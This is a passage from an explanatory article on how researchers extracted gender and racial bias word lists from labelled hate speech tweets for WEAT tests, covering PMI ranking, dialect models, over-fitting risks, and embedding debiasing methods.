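"Numpty" and "kettle" both have a higher PMI than "idiot". If a word occurs only in the hateful tweets, its overall frequency is exactly 0.3 times its frequency in those tweets, so its PMI is log2(1/0.3) = 1.74. This is the highest possible score, and it doesn't depend on how often the word occurs. "Idiot" scores lower because seven people used it in tweets that the annotators didn't find hateful.

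Any large collection of text contains many rare words. If a word unrelated to hatefulness occurs in only two tweets, there is a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both are hateful. If the dataset had 5,000 such words, we would expect about 450 to get the maximum score by luck, far more than the 40 candidates Katô and Miyao wanted for each list.

They therefore dropped every word that occurred in fewer than ten tweets. If an unrelated word occurs in ten tweets, the chance that all of them are hateful falls to about 6 in a million. The threshold gives less protection for the unhateful list, because 70 percent of the tweets in the example are unhateful, and the same word has almost a 3 percent chance of appearing only in unhateful ones. These calculations also assume that the tweets are independent, which they aren't when people copy a joke, so the threshold wouldn't remove "kettle".

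When two words had the same PMI, Katô and Miyao put the more frequent one first. This sounds like a technicality, but all the words that occur under only one label are tied at the maximum, so there could be many ties at the top of a list. The rule puts "kettle" ahead of "numpty". It does nothing for "idiot", whose score is slightly lower than theirs. (Katô and Miyao don't say whether they smoothed the estimates, meaning whether they added a small amount to each count. Smoothing would break most of the ties and lower the scores of the rarest words.)

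The maximum also depends on how common a label is, so scores from different lists aren't comparable. Among the tweets that target men or women, 54 percent target men. A word that occurs only in tweets targeting men would score 0.90, and one that occurs only in tweets targeting women would score 1.11. The difference in maximums doesn't affect the ranking within either list.

### From candidates to final gender lists

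Katô and Miyao took the 40 words with the highest PMI for each label as candidates, then selected the final words by hand. To decide how many to keep, they averaged the lengths of the standard WEAT sets for the same kind of bias. For gender these are WEAT 6, 7 and 8, which gave eight words per list.

For the hateful words, they first removed "flourish", "yall" and "females", which don't express hate. They also removed three insults for women. Such an insult would probably lie close to "she" in any embedding because of its meaning, so including it would raise the association between women and hatefulness even if the embedding had no other bias of that kind. They then kept the first eight remaining words.

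The gender words needed a different method. The candidates for tweets about men included "he's", "boy", "he", "him" and "king", along with unrelated words such as "tomorrow". The candidates for tweets about women included "women's", "lady" and "wife". Katô and Miyao picked these eight gender words and added the opposite-gender counterpart of each, such as "queen" for "king" and "husband" for "wife". They left out "guy" and "babe" because it wasn't clear what the counterparts would be.

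Pairing the words keeps the two lists equal in length and similar in topic. If only the male list had a royal title, a difference between the lists might reflect attitudes to royalty as well as gender. But pairing also means that half of the 16 gender words come from the pairing rather than the ranking. The result still overlaps with a standard list, since "boy", "he" and "him" are also among the eight male words of WEAT 7.

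| List | Final words for gender bias |
|---|---|
| Male (T1) | he's, boy, he, him, king, men's, gentleman, husband |
| Female (T2) | she's, girl, she, her, queen, women's, lady, wife |
| Hateful (A1) | evil, idiot, stupid, hate, two forms of a swear word, two forms of a racial slur |
| Unhateful (A2) | thanks, win, long, a dash, liked, top, star, national |

The dash is part of the unhateful list because Katô and Miyao took the first eight candidates, and punctuation marks count as words when software splits up a tweet.

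### Labelling tweets by dialect

The tweets weren't labelled by race, so for the racial lists Katô and Miyao also used a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) that estimates how much a text resembles the language of white, African-American, Hispanic and Asian people.

Blodgett and colleagues had no labels for race either, so they used location. They collected 59.2 million US tweets with coordinates from 2013, written by 2.8 million people, and looked up the census area for each tweet. These areas typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. For each person, they then averaged the racial make-up of those areas across the tweets. Someone who tweeted mostly from areas that were 80 percent black would have a value of about 0.8 for that group. Blodgett and colleagues treat this average as a rough indication of who the person might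 be and where they live.

They first tried a simple word list. Among words that occurred at least 3,000 times, they selected the 100 whose users' neighbourhoods were, on average, the most strongly African-American, then collected tweets from people who used these words often. They weren't satisfied with this method because the thresholds were arbitrary and it missed people who use the dialect only occasionally.

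Their final model gives each of the four groups its own distribution over words. It assumes that every tweet is a mixture of the four, and that the mixture tends to resemble the author's neighbourhood. To fit the model, a program repeatedly goes through all the words in all the tweets and assigns each one to a group at random, with probabilities proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α π_uk) / (N_m + α)

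The first fraction is the share of group k's words that are w. N_wk is how many times the program currently assigns w to group k, N_k is the number of words in that group, and β/V is a small constant that prevents zeros. In the second fraction, N_mk is how many of the tweet's other words are currently in group k, N_m is how many other words the tweet has, and π_uk is the share of group k in the neighbourhoods of the tweet's author.

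The constant α determines how much weight the neighbourhood gets. Blodgett and colleagues set it to 10, so the neighbourhood counts as much as ten words of text. For example, if five of a tweet's ten other words are in the African-American group and the author's neighbourhoods are 20 percent black, the second fraction is (5 + 10 × 0.2) / (10 + 10) = 0.35. The text alone would give 0.5 and the neighbourhood alone 0.2. A person from a mostly black area can therefore write a tweet that the model doesn't classify as African-American, and vice versa.

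The model captured real features of the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to African-American pronunciation and found that 30 were at least as likely under the African-American group as under the others. "Talmbout" ("talking about") was about 810 times as likely. The "Asian" group failed by comparison, since it mostly collected words from foreign languages.

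The model detects a way of writing. As Blodgett and colleagues point out, not all African-Americans speak African-American English, and some people who speak it are not African-American. This is why Katô and Miyao call the tweets "white-sounding" and "African-American-sounding".

Katô and Miyao assigned each test tweet to whichever of the four groups had the largest share, which gave 9,722 white-sounding tweets, 1,798 African-American-sounding ones and 3,480 others. This rule is lenient, because a tweet could count as white-sounding with a white share of only 30 percent if the other three shares were smaller. Blodgett and colleagues used a stricter rule for their own collection of African-American tweets. They required an African-American share of at least 80 percent over all of a person's tweets, and a combined Hispanic and Asian share of less than 5 percent.

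### The racial lists

Once the tweets were labelled, Katô and Miyao ranked words by PMI as before, then ran the dialect model again on each candidate word by itself to assign it to a group. Each extracted target list has 15 words and each attribute list has 19. These lengths are the rounded averages from WEAT 3, 4 and 5. The versions Katô and Miyao used have 20, 12 and 12 names per group (average 14.7) and 25, 25 and 8 attribute words per list (average 19.3).

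| List | Examples of final words for racial bias |
|---|---|
| White-sounding (T1) | amazing, awesome, nice, anyone, here's, easter, photos, weeks, the thumbs-up emoji |
| African-American-sounding (T2) | goin, bruh, bout, ain't, yall, lil, mama, sis, tryna |
| Unhateful (A1) | ready, excited, favorite, perfect, easy, playlist, blue, virgo |
| Hateful (A2) | moron, stupid, idiot, ugly, the unamused-face emoji, various swear words, three insults for women |

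Five of the 19 hateful words are forms of the same swear word, so it has a large influence on the average. Katô and Miyao removed the insults for women from the gender version but include them here, since those insults don't refer to either group in this comparison. They leave out the racial slur that was in the gender version, presumably because it refers to one of the two groups.

Some candidate words qualified for two lists. "Ugly" and "females" were each typical of both African-American-sounding tweets and hateful ones. In the final lists, "ugly" is a hateful word and "females" is an African-American-sounding one. The lists should not overlap, because a word always has a cosine of 1 with itself. If "ugly" were both a target word and an attribute word, it would raise the WEAT score in every embedding, even an unbiased one.

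The gender target words, such as "she" and "wife", refer to the people a tweet is about, while these target words, such as "tryna" (trying to), indicate something about the person writing it. That suits the extrinsic metric, which measures how a classifier treats tweets in each dialect. It also makes the lists much less obvious than the names in the standard WEAT sets, since hardly anyone asked for 15 white-sounding words would think of "easter" or "weeks".

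### An alternative that discounts rare words

PMI isn't the only way to rank words, and Monroe and colleagues had already studied the problem rare words cause in such rankings. In Senate speeches on abortion, the odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for a Republican as for a Democrat, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high.

Monroe and colleagues were also sceptical of frequency thresholds, which remove the worst cases without fixing the cause. Their example is a list in *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best indicate educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to be included, and the list begins with Lucienne, Marie-Claire and Glynnis. They suspected that many of the names occurred only ten times or slightly more. Raising the threshold to 100 would produce a list of names that occur about 100 times.

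Their own method has two parts. It adds some imaginary text to each group, in which every word has the same frequency as in a large background collection. This is called a Dirichlet prior, and it pulls the two groups towards each other unless the real data are strong enough to keep them apart. The method then divides the difference between the groups by its standard error, which is large for rare words:

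d = ln [(y1 + a) / (n1 + A − y1 − a)] − ln [(y2 + a) / (n2 + A − y2 − a)]

z = d / √(1/(y1 + a) + 1/(y2 + a))

Here y1 and y2 are the word's counts in the two groups, and n1 and n2 are the groups' total word counts. A is the number of imaginary words added to each group, and a is how many of them are this word. The first line is a log-odds ratio, which compares the odds of using the word in one group with the odds in the other. The second turns it into a z-score, which measures how sure we can be that the odds differ.

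Applying this to the invented tweets, with 1,000 imaginary words added to each group in proportion to their overall frequency, gives the following results.

| Word | Log-odds ratio d | Standard error | z-score | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.90 | 0.38 | 7.6 | 1.58 |
| kettle | 5.44 | 3.18 | 1.7 | 1.74 |
| numpty | 5.44 | 7.11 | 0.8 | 1.74 |
| thanks | −1.52 | 0.40 | −3.8 | −1.93 |

PMI with the ten-tweet threshold would rank "kettle" first, but the z-score ranks "idiot" first by a wide margin because 67 occurrences are much better evidence than ten. The size of the prior affects the scores but not the order here. If we use the entire dataset as the prior, which adds 100,000 imaginary words to each group, the z-scores for "idiot", "kettle" and "numpty" become 5.5, 2.5 and 1.1.

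With two labels, PMI and a plain log-odds ratio rank words in almost exactly the same order, because a word's PMI depends only on the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) similarly shows that an odds ratio approximates a bias measure that subtracts one PMI from another. The improvement over PMI therefore comes from the prior and above all from the standard error, rather than from log-odds themselves. It would also be possible to keep PMI and add a measure of uncertainty.

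The z-score can err in the opposite direction and rank common words too high. Suppose "the" made up 3.2 percent of the words in hateful tweets and 3.0 percent of the words in others. This difference would have a z-score of 1.7, the same as for "kettle", because "the" is so common that we can measure its frequency precisely. When Monroe and colleagues used the z-score with a weak prior on the Senate speeches, they found that function words still ranked too high. A stronger prior based on other Senate speeches moved "the", "of" and "be" out of the top 20 Republican words and brought in words like "infant" and "brutal".

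The method is still in use. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) uses it to compare stories written by language models in a study of caste and religion, because rare words dominate the ordinary log-odds ratio. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) applies it with a minimum of ten occurrences per word, and uses the z-scores to choose and size the words in word clouds. Word clouds made this way would have given Cao and colleagues a better starting point than clouds based on frequency alone.

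Common words also suit WEAT better because rare words tend to have unreliable vectors. In a list of eight words, each contributes an eighth of the average, so one bad vector can noticeably distort it.

Even a perfect ranking would leave some work to do by hand. A high z-score is good evidence that a word is more common in hateful tweets, but not that it expresses hate. For example, "females" could well be consistently more common in hateful tweets, perhaps because people who are hostile to women like to use it. Someone would still have to judge whether it belongs in a list of hateful words, a list of female words or neither.

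## How can extracted word sets over-fit the dataset?

A word set extracted from a dataset over-fits if it reflects accidental features of that dataset instead of the social bias researchers want it to represent. Its WEAT score then depends partly on what people happened to tweet about in one week or who labeled the tweets, so any correlation with the extrinsic metric may disappear on other data.

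The WinoBias lists have little of this problem, because Zhao and colleagues chose the 40 occupations before writing the sentences, so no word got onto a list by chance. But the lists for hate speech detection come from real tweets, and the candidate words that Katô and Miyao published show several ways a word can get onto a list for the wrong reason.

### Words that qualify by chance

Of the 3,431 test tweets that target men or women, 53.5 percent target men. Suppose a word has nothing to do with gender and occurs in ten of these tweets. The chance that all ten target men is 0.535^10, or about 1 in 520. If there are 2,000 such words, we would expect about four of them to occur only in tweets targeting men, which gives them the highest possible PMI with "male". The chance that all ten target women is about 1 in 2,100, so we would expect about one word to be falsely associated with women.

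Four false words among 40 candidates would be a small problem, but there could be more, because a neutral word can outrank a real gender word even if it doesn't appear only in tweets targeting one gender. Real gender words don't either, since people can easily write "he" in a tweet that targets a woman. A neutral word that appears in nine tweets targeting men and one targeting women has a PMI of about 0.75, against a maximum of 0.90, and 2,000 neutral words would include about 33 like it. "He" would rank below all of them unless at least 90 percent of its occurrences were in tweets targeting men.

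The published candidates are consistent with over-fitting. Of the first 14 words for men, six concern gender ("he's", "boy", "he", "guy", "him" and "king"). The other eight are two quotation marks, "tomorrow", "health", "past", "moment", "i'd" and "bill". In the list, "tomorrow" comes before "he", and "moment" comes before "him".

Luck may have mattered even more than these figures suggest. Katô and Miyao dropped words found in fewer than ten tweets "in the dataset". If they counted all 15,000 test tweets, of which only 23 percent target men or women, a word could pass with only two or three tweets that target either group. Three such tweets would all target men by chance 15 percent of the time.

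Choosing the gender words by hand kept "tomorrow" and the rest out of the final target lists. The unhateful list for gender had no such protection, since Katô and Miyao simply took its first eight candidates. Chance is also a bigger problem there, because most tweets are unhateful. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, counted the labels in the same tweet collection, and 68 percent of the tweets are normal or spam. At that rate, 2,000 neutral words that each occur in ten tweets would give about 42 with the maximum score, enough to fill all 40 places. (Breaking ties by frequency helps, which may be why "thanks" comes top.)

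Words like "long" and "national" can distort the measurement if they aren't neutral. Together, "win", "top", "star" and "national" sound like sports news, and an embedding may well place sports words closer to "he" than to "she". Men would then appear less associated with hatefulness than women for a reason unrelated to hate.

### Passing topics and copied text

Some words have a real but temporary connection with their label. "Kendall" and "jenner" are among the first 14 candidates for tweets targeting women. The tweets date from 30 March to 9 April 2017, and Pepsi released a widely mocked advertisement starring the model Kendall Jenner on 4 April and withdrew it the next day. Her name would have ranked just as high in a larger sample of tweets from the same days. "Health" and "bill" may have a similar origin, because the US Congress was arguing about a health care bill that spring. The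 final white-sounding list includes "Easter", and the holiday was a week after the last of these tweets.

Copied tweets make this worse. One candidate for both African-American speech and hatefulness is "bad.can", apparently the end of one sentence run into the start of the next. Ten people are unlikely to have made this typing error independently, so the tweets probably repeat a single text. "Flourish", the first hateful candidate in the gender version, is also a candidate for the same two racial lists and could have the same source, as could "itgetsworseshow", which looks like a programme's hashtag. Katô and Miyao removed retweets from the text they trained their embeddings on but didn't filter the labelled tweets, so copies could count towards the ten-tweet minimum.

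Some of the extracted words seem to come from tweets written by software. "Unfollowed" is the first unhateful candidate in the racial version, and "automatically" is the second white-sounding one. At the time, apps often posted messages on their users' behalf, reporting how many people had followed or unfollowed them. "Gemini" and "virgo" probably come from automated horoscopes. Such words are unsurprising in the unhateful class, which includes spam, but "automatically" made it into the final white-sounding list, and "following", "liked", "gemini" and "virgo" into the final unhateful one. If some of these words come from the same kinds of automated message, they will lie close together in an embedding trained on tweets from that week, and the WEAT score will count this as an association between white speech and harmless speech.

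Katô and Miyao trained the embeddings on tweets from 1 to 6 April 2017 because they expected this to improve hate speech detection. That was sensible for the classifier, but the vectors and the word lists therefore share the same passing topics. In embeddings trained on tweets from another year, "kendall" would have different neighbours.

How people collected the tweets also affects which words stand out. Sap and colleagues trained a simple classifier on another dataset, whose creators had searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from HateBase, a database of hate speech vocabulary. In the classifier, the words "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" counted as evidence against hatefulness. They are in HateBase, so the search brought in many tweets that used them in harmless senses. A list of unhateful words extracted from that dataset could therefore be mostly about baseball.

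### When dialect and hatefulness are confounded

In the racial version, 13 words and emojis are candidates for both African-American speech and hatefulness. Only one word, "virgo", is a candidate for both white-sounding speech and unhatefulness.

| Final use | Words that were candidates for both lists |
|---|---|
| African-American-sounding target words | goin, females, fa |
| Hateful attribute words | ugly, shorty, an insult for women |
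| Neither | flourish, bad.can, itgetsworseshow, two forms of a racial slur, two emojis |

Some of these aren't hateful. "Goin" is just "going", and the two emojis show a woman with medium or medium-dark skin putting her hand to her face in exasperation.

The labels are a likely cause. Sap and colleagues applied the same dialect model to the same tweets and found that the more a tweet resembled African-American English, the more likely annotators were to label it "abusive" (a correlation of 0.36) or "hateful" (0.14). A classifier trained on these labels flagged 26.0 percent of the non-abusive African-American English tweets as abusive, but only 4.5 percent of the non-abusive white English tweets.

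The correlation with "hateful" came mostly from two forms of one slur, which many African-Americans use among themselves without hostility. When Sap and colleagues left out the tweets containing either form, that correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly to 0.38. They found no single word that explained the correlation with "abusive". About 85 percent of the tweets in the merged hate speech class are abusive rather than hateful, so removing the slur from the lists, as Katô and Miyao did, leaves most of the confounding in place.

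A correlation doesn't show that the annotators were wrong, since people might use one dialect more often for abuse. To test this, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets and told some workers the likely dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1 (offensive to someone), the average rating of African-American English tweets was 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with either kind. The text was the same, so part of the original rating must have come from misreading the dialect. The workers, about three quarters of them white, may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would exaggerate the drop.

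The problem extends beyond one dataset. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged African-American English more often, and the difference tended to persist among tweets that contained the same keyword. The hateful list also depends on who labelled the data. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured how raters' identities and beliefs affect their judgements of toxic language. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes this line of research, raters who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to call African-American English toxic.

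Whether this counts as over-fitting depends on the purpose of the list. A classifier trained on these labels learns the same confusion between dialect and hatefulness, so a confounded list might predict the classifier's performance gap fairly well. But the list is a poor test of whether an embedding associates African-American speech with hatefulness, because some of its "hateful" words are just African-American speech.

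Putting each word in only one of the two lists prevents a word from being compared with itself, which would give a cosine of 1, but the lists can still over-fit the dataset. "Shorty", slang for a young woman, is now a hateful attribute word, while "lil" and "mama" are African-American-sounding target words. The same people use all three, often in the same tweets, so the words will lie close together in an embedding even if it contains no prejudice.

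### Pleasant words among the targets

The white-sounding list has a related flaw. Four of its 15 entries ("amazing", "awesome", "nice" and the thumbs-up emoji) are praise, and the unhateful attribute words include similarly positive words ("perfect", "favorite", "excited" and "success"). "Amazing" is also among the first 14 unhateful candidates in the gender version, so the same word represents white speech in one test and harmlessness in the other.

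An invented example shows how much a few such words can raise the effect size. Suppose the four entries each have an association of 0.15 with the unhateful words, and the other 11 white-sounding words and all 15 African-American-sounding ones have an association of exactly 0. The mean for the white-sounding list is 0.04, and the standard deviation over all 30 words is about 0.052, which gives an effect size of 0.77. This would usually be considered a substantial bias, although it only reflects the closeness of words such as "awesome" and "perfect".

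Mixed meanings also occur in word lists that were not extracted from a dataset. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined 178 word sets from 18 well-known papers and found a list for domestic work that contained "mom" and "mum". Those two words would push any test of whether women are associated with housework toward finding that association. A published list for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled", so the list used to measure bias already contained a stereotype.

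The confusion is harder to avoid with extracted words. A formula that compares white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets also picks up differences in topic and mood. If one group tweeted more cheerfully while the data was being collected, cheerful words would rank high for that group.

### Choices made by hand

The final lists also depend on who picks the words. There are about 77 million ways to choose eight words from 40 candidates, and many of the resulting lists would be easy to defend, even though most would be absurd.

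Removing the insults for women from the hateful list for gender is a debatable choice. It makes the test cleaner but discards part of what the dataset contains. Three of the first 14 hateful candidates are insults for women, so much of the abuse aimed at women probably contains one. A classifier's recall on those tweets will depend on how well the embedding represents these words, but the WEAT score no longer accounts for them. Keeping the insults would match the extrinsic metric more closely, while removing them would be better for measuring a stereotype separately from vocabulary.

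Such judgements can vary between lists. Katô and Miyao excluded "yall" from the hateful list for gender but kept "stressing" and the unamused-face emoji in the racial one, although these express annoyance at most. They also give no rule for picking the 19 hateful words in the racial version.

### Extracting and testing on the same tweets

The gender words come from the same tweets used to measure the performance gap, since only the test tweets have gender labels. Using test data for anything but the final test is normally a serious error in machine learning, but the damage is probably smaller here. The extraction used the tweets' labels but not the classifiers' mistakes, so nobody could have picked words that happened to go with a large gap. Ten tweets containing "tomorrow" are also only about half a percent of the tweets targeting men, so a single accidental word could hardly affect the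 gap.

Reusing the dataset does rule out claims about new data. If the words describe the abuse in these tweets better than abuse in general, a correlation will look stronger on this dataset than on others. The racial version could have avoided this risk, because the dialect model can label any tweet. The training and validation sets contain almost 85,000 tweets that could have supplied the words, although Katô and Miyao don't say which tweets they used.

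Reusing a dataset can also make a word list look more reliable than it is. Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, extracted word sets from 6.7 million US court decisions. She divided sentences into male and female by their pronouns and names, ranked the words with the z-score method of Monroe and colleagues, and sorted the 500 most gendered words by theme. In an embedding trained on the same decisions, employment words leaned towards men by 0.19 and family words leaned towards women by 0.22. Both differences are large compared with the standard deviation among ordinary words, which was 0.07.

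By comparison, the career words of WEAT 6 leaned towards men by only 0.03, and part of that list leaned towards women by 0.013. The extracted lists also passed a stability test that the standard list failed. The test checks whether a list leans the same way for each word and each gender pair, such as "he" and "she" or "him" and "her".

But the extracted lists had a big advantage, because every word in them was among the 500 most gendered in the decisions, and every employment word came from the male half. An embedding learns from which words occur together, so words selected for appearing in sentences about men will lie close to male words. If "nurse" or "typist" had been strongly gendered, it would have come from the female half and pulled the employment average the other way. The test therefore shows that Baker Gillis selected strongly gendered words, not that the lists represent employment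 better than the standard list. It would have been fairer to take the words from half of the decisions and train the embedding on the other half.

### How unstable are word sets in general?

Standard word lists can also be unreliable. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels or of history books and biographies portray women more negatively. They trained embeddings on each kind of review and measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The results were fairly consistent across lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion could depend on which list they used.

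Antoniak and Mimno tested whether two word lists differ enough to be useful by subtracting the mean vector of one from that of the other and ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to the result. Their coherence score is the gap between the two lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The career and family words of WEAT 6 scored 0.93. Two lists of surnames meant to represent black and white Americans, which share 19 of their 20 names, scored lowest at 0.05.

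Seven of the 18 papers took at least some of their words from a corpus. Antoniak and Mimno consider this method legitimate and say the resulting words are likely to be frequent in the data, but they warn that it lets in words with unintended effects unless someone cleans the list. The candidate words for hate speech illustrate this problem.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with new code because the original code wasn't public. It confirmed most of the results, including the disagreement between the female lists. It only partly reproduced the finding that a single direction in the embedding captures the contrast between two lists less well when the lists are similar. This pattern was missing for the book reviews, so a check that works on one body of text may not work on another.

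Even small changes to a word list can affect the measured bias. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) compared four measures of gender bias across 320 professions and found that the direction of a profession's bias could change with the choice of gender pair, or between the singular and the plural. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) notes that embeddings also vary with training settings and the random numbers used in training, and that this variation depends partly on how frequent and how ambiguous a word is. A topical word that just passes the ten-tweet threshold is a bad choice in terms of both frequency and ambiguity.

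Short word lists also add noise. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, simulated WEAT with eight words per list and purely random cosines, and report an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27 in about 38 percent of runs. That figure can't be right for the model they describe, because standard formulas put it below 1 percent. But more moderate scores easily arise by chance. The effect size would be beyond 0.5 in either direction in about a third of runs with eight words per target list, one in six with 15 words, and one in 85 with 50. The extracted lists have eight and 15 target words, and the longer African-American-sounding list includes both "ain't" and "aint", so it contains less independent information than its length implies.

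Some of this noise does no harm in a correlation study. Every embedding is scored with the same list, so a word included by chance doesn't change the correlation if it raises all the scores equally. The harmful noise comes from words whose vectors vary between embeddings for reasons unrelated to the bias, such as rare words or words from a copied joke.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection is to extract the words from one part of the data and measure the performance gap on another. A word that just happened to occur only in tweets targeting men would then have no advantage in the second part. Splitting the data would do little harm for the racial lists. For gender, it would mean dividing 3,431 hand-labelled tweets in half. Fewer words would reach the ten-tweet threshold, and the measured gap would have about 1.4 times as much random error. Swapping the halves and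 averaging the results would recover some of the precision. Katô and Miyao report no such split.

Resampling is a similar but weaker test. One repeatedly draws a new set of tweets at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and counts how often each word is extracted again. If "tomorrow" occurs in ten tweets targeting men and in none targeting women, no resample can contain a tweet targeting women that uses the word, so its PMI would stay at the maximum. Only the frequency threshold would exclude it, in the roughly 46 percent of resamples where it occurs in fewer than ten tweets. Words like "he" would nearly always be extracted again. Antoniak and Mimno used resampling to train 20 versions of each embedding, which tests the vectors and not the choice of words.

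Smoothing reduces the effect of chance more directly. In the table, which uses invented counts, each word gets ten extra imaginary tweets, split between men and women in the same proportion as the real tweets.

| Word | Tweets targeting men | Tweets targeting women | PMI with "male" | PMI after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| a celebrity's surname | 60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
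| he | 255 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Smoothing moves "he" above "tomorrow", but the celebrity stays first because 60 tweets are good evidence that people were talking about him. The user also has to decide how many imaginary tweets to add. Baker Gillis used a version of this method, with all the court decisions as the background text.

To keep passing topics out of the word sets, researchers need rules for excluding words, such as names, hashtags, punctuation and anything that occurs mainly in copies of one tweet. They should write the rules down before looking at the candidates and apply them to every list, so that they can't adjust a list until it gives the result they want. However, strict rules produce odd lists, such as the unhateful list that contains a dash. Baker Gillis also tried grouping the gendered words automatically by the similarity of their vectors. This removes one judgement,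 but somebody still has to decide what each group represents.

To deal with mixed meanings, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend control words. They compared stereotyped attributes with neutral words and with ordinary words about people, and estimated the uncertainty for each target word separately. The differences were mostly small and varied a lot from word to word. For the white-sounding list, a suitable control would be equally cheerful words typical of African-American English. If these were just as close to "perfect" as "awesome" is, the original result would reflect cheerfulness. Finding such words would take someone who knows the dialect well.

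The choice of words matters less if researchers report results for many lists. They could draw a thousand lists at random from the acceptable candidates and show the whole range of correlations. This doesn't require retraining the classifiers, unless the experiment also uses the lists to alter the embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing alternative lists and documenting where each came from, and van der Togt and colleagues published software for testing lists. Katô and Miyao compared each extracted set with three standard ones. That comparison shows the effect of matching, but not how much the result depends on the particular words they chose.

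None of these checks reveals a problem that affects the whole dataset, such as annotators who misread a dialect. Finding one requires testing whether the extracted words predict performance gaps on tweets that other people collected and labelled, ideally in another year. For gender, this test takes the most work, because somebody has to mark by hand whom each tweet targets. It would take much less work for race, because hate speech datasets with other annotators already exist and Sap and colleagues have applied the dialect model to three of them. Katô and Miyao's lists could be used unchanged on the other two.

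## Does the correlation appear when the word sets match?

When the word sets are extracted from the task data, the correlation is strong for coreference resolution but stays weak for hate speech detection. The evidence comes from two experiments on static embeddings. In the first, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took none of their WEAT words from the task data. Katô and Miyao then repeated the English part of that experiment with both standard and extracted word sets, and added a test for racial bias.

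### Changing an embedding's bias on purpose

To get enough data points for a correlation, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues both increased and reduced the bias of an ordinary embedding, whereas earlier researchers had only tried to reduce it. They used two methods. Dataset balancing changes the text an embedding learns from, which suits a large company that trains its own embeddings. Attract-Repel changes the finished vectors, so a small company can apply it to an embedding it has downloaded.

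Dataset balancing deletes sentences from the training data to change an embedding's bias. "She was a talented housekeeper" fits a gender stereotype, while "He was a talented housekeeper" and "She was a talented analyst" go against it. Deleting some of the stereotypical sentences before training a new embedding should reduce the bias, because "she" and "housekeeper" occur together less often. Deleting anti-stereotypical sentences should increase the bias.

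Suppose a corpus has 300 sentences that mention a housekeeper and a woman, and 100 that mention a housekeeper and a man. Deleting half of the 300 lowers the ratio from 3:1 to 1.5:1. If we delete all of them, only the sentences about men remain, and the embedding may associate housekeepers with men, contrary to the stereotype. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deleted less than 5 percent of the text to keep the corpus about the same size.

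*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) introduced Attract-Repel for a different purpose, to separate antonyms in word embeddings. Embeddings trained only on text often place antonyms close together, since people use words like "vacant" and "occupied" in similar sentences. Attract-Repel uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The resulting vectors matched human judgements of similarity better and improved a system that tracks what a user wants during a dialogue.

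The algorithm works through small batches of word pairs. For words x and y that should attract each other, it finds the other word t in the batch that is most similar to x, then computes a cost:

attract cost = max(0, m + x · t − x · y)

It does the same from the side of y. The dot products measure similarity, and m is a margin that the user sets. The cost is zero once y is more similar to x than t is, by at least m. For words that should repel each other, t is instead the word in the batch that is least similar to x:

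repel cost = max(0, m + x · y − x · t)

A third term penalizes each vector's distance from its original position, multiplied by a constant λ, to keep words from losing their meaning. The program adjusts the vectors in small steps to lower the sum of the terms.

To reduce bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues treated anti-stereotypical pairs such as "she" and "analyst" as synonyms, and stereotypical pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To increase bias, they swapped the two. Suppose "nurse" has a similarity of 0.20 with "he", and the most similar other word in the batch is "she", at 0.45. With a margin of 0, the attract loss for "nurse" and "he" is 0.25, and it reaches zero once "he" is as close to "nurse" as "she" is. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1.25, and it reaches zero only if "he" is more similar to "nurse" than "she" is by 1.0. This hardly ever happens, so training keeps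 pulling "he" and "nurse" together. The formula has no term that favors equal distances, and strong settings can push an embedding well past neutral.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues decided against the best-known debiasing method, which removes a "gender direction" from the vectors. Other researchers had found that this leaves a word's nearest neighbours much the same, so the WEAT score could improve without any real change for a downstream system. Plots of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' own embeddings showed that balancing and Attract-Repel do move whole clusters of words.

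Both methods need word lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues merged the words of WEAT 6, 7 and 8, added the 100 nearest neighbours from an existing embedding, and removed odd entries by hand, which left 200 to 400 words per list. They also tried the exact WEAT words without neighbours, and the trends were similar but smaller.

### The first experiment: standard word sets

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on Wikipedia for coreference resolution and on tweets for hate speech detection. For each variant, they computed the WEAT effect size, then trained a neural coreference system or a tweet classifier on it and measured the performance gap. They kept the vectors fixed during this second stage so that training couldn't remove a bias by adjusting them.

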